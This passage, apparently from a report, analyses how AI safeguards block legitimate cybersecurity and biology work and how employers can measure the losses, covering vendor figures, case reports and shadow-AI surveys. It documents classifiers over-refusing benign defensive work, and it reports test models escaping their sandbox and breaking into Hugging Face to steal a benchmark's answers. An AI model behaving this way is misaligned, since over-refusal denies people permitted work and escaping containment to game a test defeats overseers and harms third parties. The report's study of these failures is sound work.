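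The August announcement also gave no rate of missed harmful requests. The only check it reported was that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. A fall in fallbacks is an improvement only if the classifier still catches about as many dangerous requests as before, since a classifier that never fired would eliminate fallbacks entirely. The September system card gives some evidence on missed requests for cybersecurity. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's classifiers on a set of harmful examples, and they flagged practically all of them. But a test that a classifier passes so easily cannot show whether a later version has become slightly worse.

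### Four categories and a boundary that moved

The cybersecurity figures depend on which blocks Anthropic regards as mistakes. It divides use into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block prohibited use, high-risk dual use and, as a safety margin, much low-risk dual use, so only blocks on the fourth category, benign use, are plain errors.

Anthropic prohibits some techniques that it acknowledges defenders regularly use, such as evading antivirus software or moving data out of a network, because they offer far more to attackers than to defenders. The high-risk dual-use category covers what security testers do every day, where whether a request is legitimate or criminal depends on who is asking and with what authority. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't verify either. The benign category includes incident response and reverse-engineering malware. Models refused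 both fairly often in the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, so many of those refusals would be errors under Anthropic's rules.

In September Anthropic relaxed one of its restrictions on Fable, which had aimed to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Fable 5.1 may now help any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable form in which programmers write software. It is still not allowed to search compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders usually have the source.

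*Made with Fable 5.1* says that the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". It also says that Claude Code users can expect "around 60% fewer interventions per session" from the cybersecurity safeguards than with Fable 5. False positives are only the mistaken interventions, so the two statements are equivalent only if nearly all interventions were mistakes, or if the intended ones fell by the same proportion. Anthropic says that the permission to search for vulnerabilities explains part of the fall, so some of the blocks that disappeared had been intended under the old rules.

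In an invented example, a security team using Fable 5 has 100 blocks a month: 40 on harmless debugging, 40 on searches for flaws in source code and 20 on penetration tests. After the update, the debugging blocks fall to 20, the searches are no longer blocked and the 20 penetration test blocks remain. Total blocks fall by 60 per cent, but the classifier's errors under the old rules fall only by half, from 40 to 20. The penetration tester is blocked as often as before.

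The team still benefits from the policy change as much as it would from a better classifier. But unlike a more accurate classifier, a looser rule adds some risk, and a single percentage does not show how much of the fall came from each.

Anthropic's measurements on defensive coding come closer to isolating the classifier's accuracy, because the company sampled defensive sessions from people using Opus 4.7 and 4.8 instead of counting blocks on Fable itself. Users who had learned that Fable would block certain work might have stopped sending it, and the count would have fallen even if the classifier had not improved. Sessions from other models avoid much of that problem.

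### Fable 5.2 and the remaining blocks

Anthropic's next release, Fable 5.2, came in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in the company's early testing, with reductions of about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and about 40 per cent in biology. The figures cover Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork but not the API. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before.

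If nearly all blocks belonged to these two subjects, the three percentages reveal the mix. Let c be the share of Fable 5.1's blocks that concerned cybersecurity:

60c + 40(1 − c) = 55

This gives c = 0.75, so about three-quarters of the blocks concerned cybersecurity and a quarter biology. The published numbers are probably rounded, and if each is off by up to 2.5 points, c could be between 0.5 and 1. Still, cybersecurity had probably become the larger problem across these three products, whereas biology had dominated on Claude.ai before the August update.

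The reductions can be combined only roughly, because Anthropic changed its measure each time, from biology fallbacks in tests to interventions per session in Claude Code and then to blocks on three products. If cybersecurity blocks fell by 60 per cent in September and by 60 per cent again in November, 16 of every 100 would remain. For biology, cuts of 85 and 40 per cent would leave 9 of every 100. The June classifier had raised the number of cybersecurity flags by an unknown amount, so part of the September improvement may only have undone that increase.

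Safeguards still often interrupt the work of cybersecurity and biology specialists. According to Anthropic's current help page, people who use Fable models for routine cybersecurity tasks should "expect high fallback rates". The page also lists biology, distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) and frontier model development as the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September. Biology had been almost entirely blocked about three months earlier. Toxicologists benefit little from the improvement because the classifier is still designed to block many of their requests.

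Safeguards now seem to hinder scientific work as a whole only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, on a benchmark of scientific research by agents. Anthropic gave a standard error of about 4 points per model on this test for the previous generation, so the 0.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

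### Delays instead of refusals

OpenAI's safeguards can delay users even without refusing a request or changing the model. According to an OpenAI help page on its GPT-5.6 models, some requests involving cybersecurity or biology trigger an additional automated check, and the user waits while it runs. If the answer passes, it continues as normal. Otherwise, the user gets a message that the content can't be shown. While waiting, the user can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. OpenAI says it will not silently switch models through this control, so the user decides whether to wait or use the weaker model.

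The check can also apply to unrelated work. If automated systems flag many of an account's requests as risky, OpenAI may temporarily check every request the account makes to the larger GPT-5.6 models. Further flagged requests extend this period. A security analyst who works on malware in the morning could therefore wait longer for help with a holiday rota in the afternoon.

None of these delays would appear in a count of refusals or fallbacks. The help page does not give their typical length, but even short delays add up. In a hypothetical case, an analyst who made 100 requests a day and waited 20 seconds for each check would wait about 33 minutes a day, and every request would still count as a success. The productivity loss would be smaller than the waiting time if the analyst did other work in the meantime.

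Account-wide checks also complicate comparisons, because they can delay a harmless request, such as one about holiday rotas, over something the same person asked earlier. An employer that sorted delays by subject might wrongly conclude that the classifier was flagging holiday rotas. Something similar may apply to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, whose safeguards consider what Anthropic calls "account trust signals". Two colleagues could send the same request and get different treatment.

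### Why unannounced weakening defeats measurement

Every figure so far depends on a safeguard that leaves some trace. For its first two days, Fable 5 also had a hidden limit on help with developing frontier language models, which left none. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the original system card, which named three possible methods. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal signals with "steering vectors" while it wrote the answer, or use fine-tuning that changes a small part of the model. In each case Fable 5 itself would answer, so the user would see no notice and no change in the model label.

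Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The effect would not be negligible for those organisations. If they sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30 per cent of their requests (0.03 / 0.1) would have received weakened answers. If they sent ten times as much as the average customer, which is plausible for AI developers, the share would be at least 3 per cent.

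A weakened answer leaves researchers no clues, because there is no refusal, fallback, retry or change of tool to count. If the answer is poor, the worker will probably blame the model or the difficulty of the task.

Comparing average quality would not help either. Suppose the weakening lowered the success rate on affected requests from 80 to 60 per cent (invented figures). The average across all traffic would fall by 0.006 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about 700 million requests in each group, by the rule of thumb used earlier for planning a trial. An AI laboratory would need only 64 in each group if it knew which requests to examine and could send them to an unweakened copy of the model, which ordinary customers did not have.

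Even a customer who noticed a decline could not have been sure of the cause, because ordinary product changes, a hidden safeguard and a run of difficult tasks can all look the same from outside. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalls that developers had complained earlier in the year that unannounced changes to Claude Code had made it worse.

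After the reversal, Anthropic revised the system card and wrote in its list of changes that these safeguards are "no longer different in nature" from the others. Requests in a narrow set of areas, such as the infrastructure for training models across many machines, now fall back visibly to Opus 5. An affected company can count these fallbacks and complain about them. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. For measurement, though, a visible safeguard with more errors is better than a hidden one with fewer, because customers can find the errors.

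### How an employer can measure its own losses

Vendors' figures average over customers whose work differs greatly, so an employer that wants to know its own loss has to keep its own records. Most of the information already passes through its systems. For every request, it should try to record the following:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The product, the model requested and the model that answered | Finding fallbacks, and counting the later messages that stay on the weaker model |
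| The stop reason on the API, or the notice in an app | Separating safeguards from technical faults |
| A conversation number and a coded worker number | Linking a block to retries and to earlier requests |
| The worker's job | Finding the groups that lose most |
| Attached files, searches and connected services | Tracing blocks that somebody else's text triggered |
| The time until the answer was complete | Finding delays |

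The first row needs care. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker Opus model after a fallback, so one event may affect thirty messages. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests in which Claude Code recorded its switches in a separate log, so an employer that saved only the answers would have missed them. Invoices are a poor substitute for either record because Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, but not for those that its cybersecurity classifiers block at that stage, and these may be the largest group.

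#### Labelling a sample

The next step is to estimate how many flags were raised on legitimate work. The hypothetical company with 500 staff sends about 183,000 requests a month. Suppose its logs contain 2,400 flags, and reviewers judge 225 of a random sample of 300 to be legitimate and harmless. The company can then estimate that 75 per cent of its flags, or about 1,800, were false blocks. The margin of error with 300 labels is about 5 percentage points, so the true number is probably between 1,700 and 1,900 if the reviewers judged correctly.

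At least one reviewer should know the job, and each should record whether the work was legitimate and, separately, which of the vendor's categories it belongs to. A contracted penetration test is legitimate, but the vendor blocks it on purpose, so feedback will achieve little, though a trusted access programme might help. A blocked software update is a mistake that the vendor will probably want to hear about.

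Real attackers are rare among a company's own staff, so a high share of blocks could be false even if the vendor's classifier is good. The sample measures how much the safeguard reduces productivity at this company, but contains too few real attacks to measure the safeguard's security benefit.

Reviewers also need to read some answers that no safeguard flagged, because the model itself may have refused or given a vague answer. Suppose they read 1,000 and find five clear cases. At that rate, there would be about 900 degraded outputs in the month, but because the estimate rests on only five cases, the true total could be anywhere from about 300 to 2,100. The company would learn little more than that hidden losses may be as large as the visible ones. Reading only answers on security, medicine and other sensitive subjects would narrow the range for the same effort, but it would miss any problems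 elsewhere.

#### Following the work after a block

To estimate how much time workers lose to blocks, the company needs to know what they did after each one. It can group a worker's messages about the same task and record whether the worker retried, switched back to the stronger model, accepted the weaker answer or stopped. The time between the first block and a usable answer is a reasonable estimate of the delay, although it includes any breaks the worker took.

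People also stop for ordinary reasons, such as having what they need. The company should therefore compare blocked requests with similar answered ones, as Kireyev did with public chat logs. If 34 per cent of workers stopped after a false block and 22 per cent stopped after a similar answered request (invented figures), blocks explain 12 percentage points. With 1,800 false blocks a month, that is 216 abandoned tasks, rather than the 612 from a simple count. The company can then phone a few of these workers and ask what happened to the task.

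Companies can also compare services when a vendor updates a safeguard on one before another. On 6 August, Anthropic changed its biology classifier in its own apps and platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. A company that used Fable 5 both directly and through Amazon could have compared the two while only the direct service had the new version. If fallbacks fell from 3.0 to 1.2 per cent of requests on the direct service and from 2.8 to 2.6 per cent on Amazon's over the same days (again, invented figures), the update would account for about 1.6 points of the 1.8-point fall on the direct service. Changes in the work would account for the rest. This works only if similar teams use both services and the company started logging before the update.

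#### Reporting by job

A monthly total would bury the most useful finding. The 1,800 false blocks might be distributed like this:

| Job (invented figures) | Staff | False blocks in a month | Blocks per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security analysts | 10 | 900 | 90 |
| Laboratory staff | 10 | 540 | 54 |
| Software developers | 80 | 240 | 3 |
| Everyone else | 400 | 120 | 0.3 |
| Whole company | 500 | 1,800 | 3.6 |

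Few people are near the average of 3.6 blocks per person, because twenty of the 500 have 80 per cent of the blocks. The company could remove most of the problem by getting those twenty verified access or a different model. Relaxing its own filters for the other 480 would help very little. The report should also show lost hours and abandoned tasks for each job, since three blocks that each end a developer's overnight run may disrupt more work than ninety that an analyst can clear in a few seconds each.

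Reporting usage data for small groups threatens privacy because colleagues can easily guess whose requests were counted. Workers who think a flagged request counts against them will also avoid making requests that might be flagged, so the measurement would change the behavior it is meant to record. The company should tell staff what it records and that a blocked request is not a sign of misconduct, and it should keep the logs out of performance reviews.

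#### What the logs still miss

Even careful logs cover only the work that people bring to the approved tool. An analyst blocked ninety times in a month may stop asking about malware, and the next report will show fewer blocks, which will look like an improvement. The company can watch for this by tracking total requests as well as blocks for each job role. If analysts make half as many requests about malware but handle as many incidents as before, they are doing that work without the approved tool. The logs cannot show whether they have gone back to doing it by hand, opened a personal account or installed an open-weight model on a spare laptop.

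## Case reports of blocked work and what people did next

A company's logs stop when a worker leaves the approved tool, but some people have publicly described what they did after a block. Their accounts can show that a kind of loss exists and how it came about, but not how common it is, because people rarely write about a tool that worked. The most detailed account comes from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and ran into safeguards while investigating a break-in.

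### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the company's production infrastructure. The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's software run the intruder's code. It then collected credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, which helped it spot the intrusion.

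Responders to an intrusion at Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. They needed to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent the material to leading hosted models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face said the AI analysis took hours, when such work usually takes days.

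Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the blocked tasks as malware analysis and incident-response analysis. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's 27 July timeline identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, whose safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. GLM-5.2 worked out how the intruder had disguised its data, decoded the hidden programs and built an interface for reading the log. The July disclosure blamed the plural "providers", so another company's models may have refused as well.

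Fable's blocks were errors under Anthropic's rules for Fable 5, which treat log analysis and incident response as benign. The blocks were also fairly predictable, because an incident responder has to submit the same commands that a classifier looks for, and Anthropic had made Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier stricter about two weeks earlier. Falling back from Fable to Opus, Anthropic's usual remedy, would probably not have helped, since Opus blocked the work too.

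#### Where the intruder came from

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. To measure the models' maximum ability, it had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers it uses in its products. The models escaped from the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to the test, and took them from its production database. In an August technical report, OpenAI attributed much of the activity to the unreleased model. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with OpenAI's cooperation, counted about 700 agents among the attackers.

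OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. The responders therefore did their first analysis without knowing who had attacked them or why.

The incident is good evidence that safeguards can block defenders, but it doesn't show whether they stop criminals, because the attacker was a set of models whose developer had switched off safeguards for a test. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quoted David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as concluding that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security", which is a fair description of the blocked analysis. The article appeared a day before OpenAI's statement, when readers could easily imagine that the attacker was a criminal with an unrestricted model.

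#### What the block cost

Hugging Face has not said how long the block delayed its work. The agents were active on its systems until 13 July, and the company published its findings on 16 July, so the failed requests, the switch to GLM-5.2 and the first full analysis probably took no more than about three days together. The block can account for only part of that time.

The saving of days comes from comparing GLM-5.2's analysis with analysis by people, not with analysis by the hosted models. Nobody has reported how long Fable 5 would have taken on the same log, or whether it would have found more. The saving suggests that a company without a substitute model would lose most of the difference between hours and days. Hugging Face was unusually well prepared because it works with open-weight models every day and has the hardware to run them. One reader who commented on the disclosure asked whether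 a much smaller model would be enough for companies without that experience and hardware.

Wages are a poor guide to the cost of such a delay, because an hour's delay during a break-in could cost far more than an hour's pay. In the worked example of the company with 500 staff, a false block cost $8.80, based on wages for the minutes lost. Here, the responders needed the analysis to learn which credentials the intruder had taken, and a stolen credential stays usable until someone revokes it.

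Running the model in-house also kept all attacker data and credentials on Hugging Face's systems. The company called this a second benefit, and some security teams would choose a local model for that reason alone, so part of the effort of switching had a useful result.

Hugging Face advised having a capable model tested and ready to run on one's own machines before an incident, but stressed that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Clem Delangue, its chief executive, went further, telling Forlini that defenders cannot rely on tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag their account in the middle of an attack. As Forlini notes, Delangue's business is built around open models, so this lesson suits the company commercially. The basic facts are better supported, because OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack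 with open models when the two teams first spoke.

*The safety penalty*, an August post by Cisco's security research group, Talos, advises organisations to monitor how often models refuse and to plan around the results. A security team could start by submitting the log of an old incident to its usual model to see whether the safeguards block the analysis, before a real incident depends on it.

### What security researchers reported

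On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure, TechCrunch published interviews with offensive security researchers, who find flaws by attacking systems. Antipov's *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (2026) summarised the interviews in Russian, and Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) summarised them in French. So the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

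Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, explained why defenders need to attempt exploits. A suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration, and often the only way to find out is to try to exploit it. A team that can't do this may fix a harmless bug before a dangerous one. Anley compares requests for exploits to a hammer, which builders need but which can also be used as a weapon. Anthropic blocks exploit development as a deliberate policy, so a more accurate classifier would not reduce the lost time Anley describes.

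Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complained that the limits change almost from one day to the next, even inside the programmes that give vetted users fewer blocks. According to Antipov, people in the industry report that the same request may get a detailed answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal on another. Researchers then spend time rewording requests and proving that their work is legitimate. When refusals are unpredictable, a team has a reason to try again every time instead of planning around the gap after one attempt.

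Thompson believes that this pushes law-abiding researchers towards open-weight models such as GLM, and Begeek made that the headline. The other interviews only partly support the claim. Paolo Stagno is chief technology officer of Crowdfense, which trades in undisclosed software flaws. Stagno's team uses leading hosted models mainly for reverse engineering and local models to search for flaws. Stagno finds the vetting programmes patronising, but the team uses local models for confidentiality. An unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars and might leak from a cloud service, so looser safeguards would not bring that work back to Anthropic or OpenAI.

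Another researcher, Giuseppe Cali, uses AI to understand code and build supporting tools but prefers to find the flaws without it. Safeguards do little to hinder someone who works this way. By contrast, an anonymous researcher at a smartphone component maker outside Anthropic's vetting programme said the tools are almost useless once they detect security work.

None of these people estimated how many hours they had lost. Several also work for companies that would benefit from looser rules, and a reporter writing about obstructive safeguards will look for people who have run into them.

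Practitioners are more reliable about what happened to them than about why. When Fable 5 launched in June, the security specialist Matt Suiche complained in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* that a request for secure code counted as cybersecurity work and went to a weaker model. His account of the downgrade is credible, and the downgrade was probably a mistake, since writing secure code is ordinary good practice in software development. Suiche thought any word connected with cybersecurity set off the safeguard, but this is unlikely because Fable 5 answered all 15 computer security questions in the outside test from the same month.

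### Five responses to a block

The people in these accounts responded in five ways, each of which left them with some cost.

| Response | Who reported it | Cost that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the request | Researchers whom Thompson describes | Time spent on wording instead of analysis |
| Use an older model | Suiche, through automatic fallback | A weaker answer, and sometimes another block |
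| Use an open-weight model | Hugging Face, researchers whom Thompson describes | Hardware, setup and checking |
| Apply for vetted access | Hugging Face, after the incident | Paperwork, waiting and some remaining blocks |
| Give up on AI for the task | Nobody directly; the smartphone researcher comes closest | The whole benefit of the tool |

An older model often has looser safeguards, but it may still refuse. After Claude Code blocked a one-line security fix, the engineer behind ./techtipsy complained that the older model Claude suggests also gets in the way of protecting a service. Opus did not solve the problem for Hugging Face either.

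Vetted access for professionals came too late for Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted the company to its programme only after the two had begun to investigate the attack together. An organisation that applies when an incident begins may wait days for approval, so vetted access helps only those who obtain it in advance. The engineer objected that members give up their exemption from data retention and so expose their employer's intellectual property.

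These accounts cannot replace the invented shares for each response in the earlier worked example, because they will overstate how often people switch models and understate how often they give up, the response that reduced productivity the most in that example. A switch to a Chinese model during a cyberattack is more likely to be reported than a worker doing a blocked task by hand.

### Complaints on a public issue tracker

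Claude Code users can report faults publicly on GitHub. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, summarising an article in The Register, reported more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about policy blocks on seemingly harmless content, a steep rise since October 2025. Users blamed an updated classifier in Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026).

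Complaint counts don't show how many people were blocked, because nobody knows what share of blocked users complain. Thirty reports would mean 600 blocked users if one in 20 files a report, or 30,000 if one in 1,000 does. Those who complain also tend to be confident programmers who know that the list exists and are annoyed enough to write, while an office worker with the same problem may only close the window.

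A rise in complaints is somewhat more informative than their number, but it could have several causes. The classifier may have blocked more harmless work, Claude Code may have gained users, or people may have become more willing to complain after reading other complaints. Opus 4.7 also came out on 16 April, halfway through the month. Anthropic could separate these causes by dividing each day's complaints by the number of active users and checking for a jump on the release date. Without those figures, the rise is a good reason to look for a fault, but it doesn't show how large the fault is.

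The count also misses complaints made elsewhere. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported policy blocks on requests to change a setting from true to false and to write "Hello, world!". Something other than these words very probably triggered the blocks, possibly the parts of the project and earlier conversation that coding tools usually send with each request. A user who sees only the short request cannot identify the cause.

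Complaints are most useful for revealing faults that no test designer thought of. SC Media lists blocks on Russian prompts, computational structural biology and teaching material for cybersecurity labs. It also mentions users whom Anthropic had exempted for security work but who found that the exemption didn't work in the API. A test set of look-alike prompts would never find that fault, because the prompts don't cause it. A single confirmed report is enough to show that the fault exists, even if the person who filed it isn't a typical user.

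### Data retention as a barrier

Some employers lost the use of Fable 5 because of a data retention rule, even though the model had not refused any of their requests. Anthropic introduced the rule with this model and kept customers' prompts and answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* described the rule as mandatory for all traffic, and it applied on every platform that offered the model. Anthropic explained that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and deletes it immediately will miss the pattern. It had also seen attackers use credentials stolen from business customers, and this is hard to detect without a record of normal use.

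Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the data-retention rule hard to accept. A company that lets another vendor hold its data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Strict rules also govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. According to CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, Microsoft reportedly told its employees just after the launch that its lawyers were reviewing the retention terms, which in effect restricted internal use of the model.

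CX Today reports that Anthropic can keep an exchange for up to two years if its classifiers flag it as a possible violation. If they flag a confidential contract by mistake, Anthropic could therefore store it about 24 times longer than usual. For a law firm, this may do more harm than the interruption.

An employer that avoids Fable 5 altogether probably loses far more than it would from fallbacks. By the earlier estimate, the average user loses about 0.2 points on the Artificial Analysis index to fallbacks, while an employer that keeps all its work on Opus 4.8 loses Fable 5's whole four-point lead, or 20 times as much. The four-point loss applies only to employers that would otherwise have used Fable 5 for everything, and many routine tasks don't need the stronger model. None of this loss would appear in a count of refusals, because the employer never sends the requests.

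On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Customers can keep the retained data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, but they send any flags to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the material. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that monitoring remains a condition of using the models. OpenAI had introduced a similar arrangement a month earlier, which *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* identifies as Private Safety Processing.

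Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage. Their staff may also need to review flags, many of which are likely to be false because misuse is rare inside most companies. But these reviewers should recognise legitimate work faster than an outsider would.

Anthropic announced the system two months after Fable 5 went back on sale, and eligible customers then received a temporary exemption from retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic's help page *Covered Models*, which also covers November's Fable 5.2, describes a phased introduction from autumn 2026. Anthropic says the new storage options don't change how the models behave, so a bank that starts using Fable because of them will meet the same refusals and fallbacks as every other customer.

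## Surveys and network logs on unapproved AI tools

Surveys and monitoring software cover many more workers than published case reports do, and most find widespread shadow AI. But they rarely record why someone used an unapproved tool, so they measure the amount of shadow AI much better than they measure how much of it overcaution causes.

### How many workers use unapproved tools

The best-documented large survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). More than 32,000 of them were workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

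The researchers asked employees who use AI how often they had used it at work "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". Thirteen per cent answered "rarely" and 31 per cent "sometimes" or more often, a total of 44 per cent. Since 27 per cent of all employees never used AI at work, that 44 per cent of users is about 32 per cent of all employees.

This is only an approximate measure of shadow AI, because someone may break a policy while using an approved tool, for example by pasting a customer list into it. Employees can also use unapproved tools without breaking a policy if their employer doesn't have one. Only about two in five employees said that their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and 56 per cent of the AI users had used it at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

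In a separate question about access, which allowed several answers, 70 per cent of AI users said they used free public tools for work, 42 per cent used tools provided by their employer and 18 per cent used public tools that they paid for themselves. At least 12 per cent used both free and employer-provided tools, because 70 and 42 add up to 112. The 58 per cent who did not use employer-provided tools were not all using shadow AI, because some employers allow free tools.

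Later surveys define the problem differently. The analyst firm Gartner (2026) reported on personal tools, and Dynamic Business describes its sample. MarketingProfs summarised a Cybernews poll about tools the employer had not approved. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) did not ask about approval, but it used a panel recruited from randomly chosen addresses, which makes its sample more representative than one of volunteers.

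| Source | Sample | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Workers in 47 countries, 2024–25 | AI users who had broken a policy or guideline | 44% |
| MarketingProfs | 1,003 US workers, August 2025 | Workers who use unapproved AI tools | 59% |
| Gartner | 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries, early 2026 | Staff with a company AI tool who also use personal ones for business | 88% |
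| Epoch AI | 2,021 US adults, March 2026 | Employed free-tier users who use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks | 38% |

Each figure has a different definition and denominator, so together they do not show a rise from 44 to 88 per cent. "Unapproved" is also a loose term. In the Cybernews poll, 57 per cent said their direct manager knew about their unapproved tools and supported using them. A security department would count these people as breaking the rules, but they might reasonably believe they have permission.

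Companies that sell security products publish many similar surveys. In HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, an executive at Okta, which sells access controls, put the share of workers using unapproved AI at 52 per cent. That is close to the other estimates, but Okta benefits when employers worry about shadow AI. A cautious estimate from all the surveys is that between a third and three-fifths of workers have used AI in ways their employer had not approved, many of them only occasionally.

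### Why surveys, logs and software scans disagree

Surveys and company logs miss different users of unapproved AI tools, so their totals differ. A survey may count an employee who used a chatbot on a phone once last spring, but that use will not appear in any company log. Someone who runs an unapproved coding agent every day may deny it in a survey and still leave traces on a laptop.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
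|---|---|---|
| Survey | Use on any device, including phones | Use that people hide, forget or believe is allowed |
| Network logs | Connections from company devices to known AI services | Personal devices, many laptops outside the office, models that run locally |
| Software inventory | Installed products | Home-made scripts, and whether anyone uses the product |
| Scan of running programs | Programs connected to an AI service at that moment | Short-lived programs, virtual machines, unknown services |

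Sorting the traffic by account does not reliably separate business use from private use. CIO Influence's *Employees Use Their Personal AI Accounts for Work 64% of the Time* reports an analysis by Harmonic Security, a vendor of monitoring tools, of almost two million minutes of AI sessions. About 65 per cent of the activity on personal and free accounts was business use, while 46 per cent of employees' personal activity ran through company-paid tools. An employer that counted every personal account as shadow AI would include a good deal of private use.

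AI agents are harder to find than chatbots because an agent can be a short script that calls a model, with no installer or web page. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built Agent Detector, a scanner for Windows machines, and tested it in November. An agent typically keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so do many ordinary programming tools. Agent Detector therefore also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider, using a list of 184 addresses and names and Windows' record of sites the machine recently looked up.

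The researchers tested the scanner on 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, running each five times on one laptop. The agents mostly contacted real AI services using invalid keys, so they left realistic traces but got no answers. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which copied agents but contacted a service unrelated to AI. The table includes a detection if it occurred in most of the five runs.

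| Detection method | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known products | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of scripting programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation, which is good evidence that behaviour alone cannot identify an AI agent. The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence, because Canale and Soulis had corrected their scanner after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases. The test was also small. A scanner that wrongly flagged a quarter of all harmless workloads would still pass nine in a row about one time in 13.

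The scans also ran within seconds of each agent starting, when agents are easiest to detect. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, and Agent Detector can recognise these services only while Windows keeps a record of the address lookup, which is at most about five minutes. In normal use Agent Detector scans once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent that had kept such a connection open for longer than that.

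Canale and Soulis scanned an intermittent agent at 40 random moments and found it 15 times, or 38 per cent. If one scan a day took place while the agent was in use, and the scans were independent, a month of scans would almost certainly find someone who ran it every working day but would miss most people who ran it once. The length of the reporting period can therefore change the total as much as the choice of tool.

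These gaps matter when an organisation reports having no shadow agents. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water systems between December 2025 and April 2026. Leaders at 26 of the operators described shadow AI as common, and one estimated that 80 or 90 per cent of staff used it, but they reported no unapproved agents. Many of the operators relied on tools that monitor web use and uploads, which can miss a home-made agent. One organisation's system recorded over 1,300 data-protection events in a month, but that total doesn't show how many employees were involved.

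### Shadow AI and the cost of data breaches

Employers often justify controls on shadow AI with figures from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. For the 2025 edition, the Ponemon Institute interviewed people at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. When asked whether they had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, 20 per cent said yes, 69 per cent said no and 11 per cent were unsure.

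The study included only organisations that had a breach, so the share of all organisations with a breach involving shadow AI must be lower than the "one in five" that people sometimes quote. A breach involving shadow AI was also not necessarily caused by it. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with high levels of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none, a difference of $670,000.

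IBM's next edition (2026) covers 602 organisations that had breaches up to February 2026 and puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that the share of breaches with a shadow AI incident rose to 43 per cent, and that their average cost rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million. These figures imply that the other 57 per cent cost about $4.69 million on average, or $700,000 less. The same calculation for 2025 gives a gap of about $240,000.

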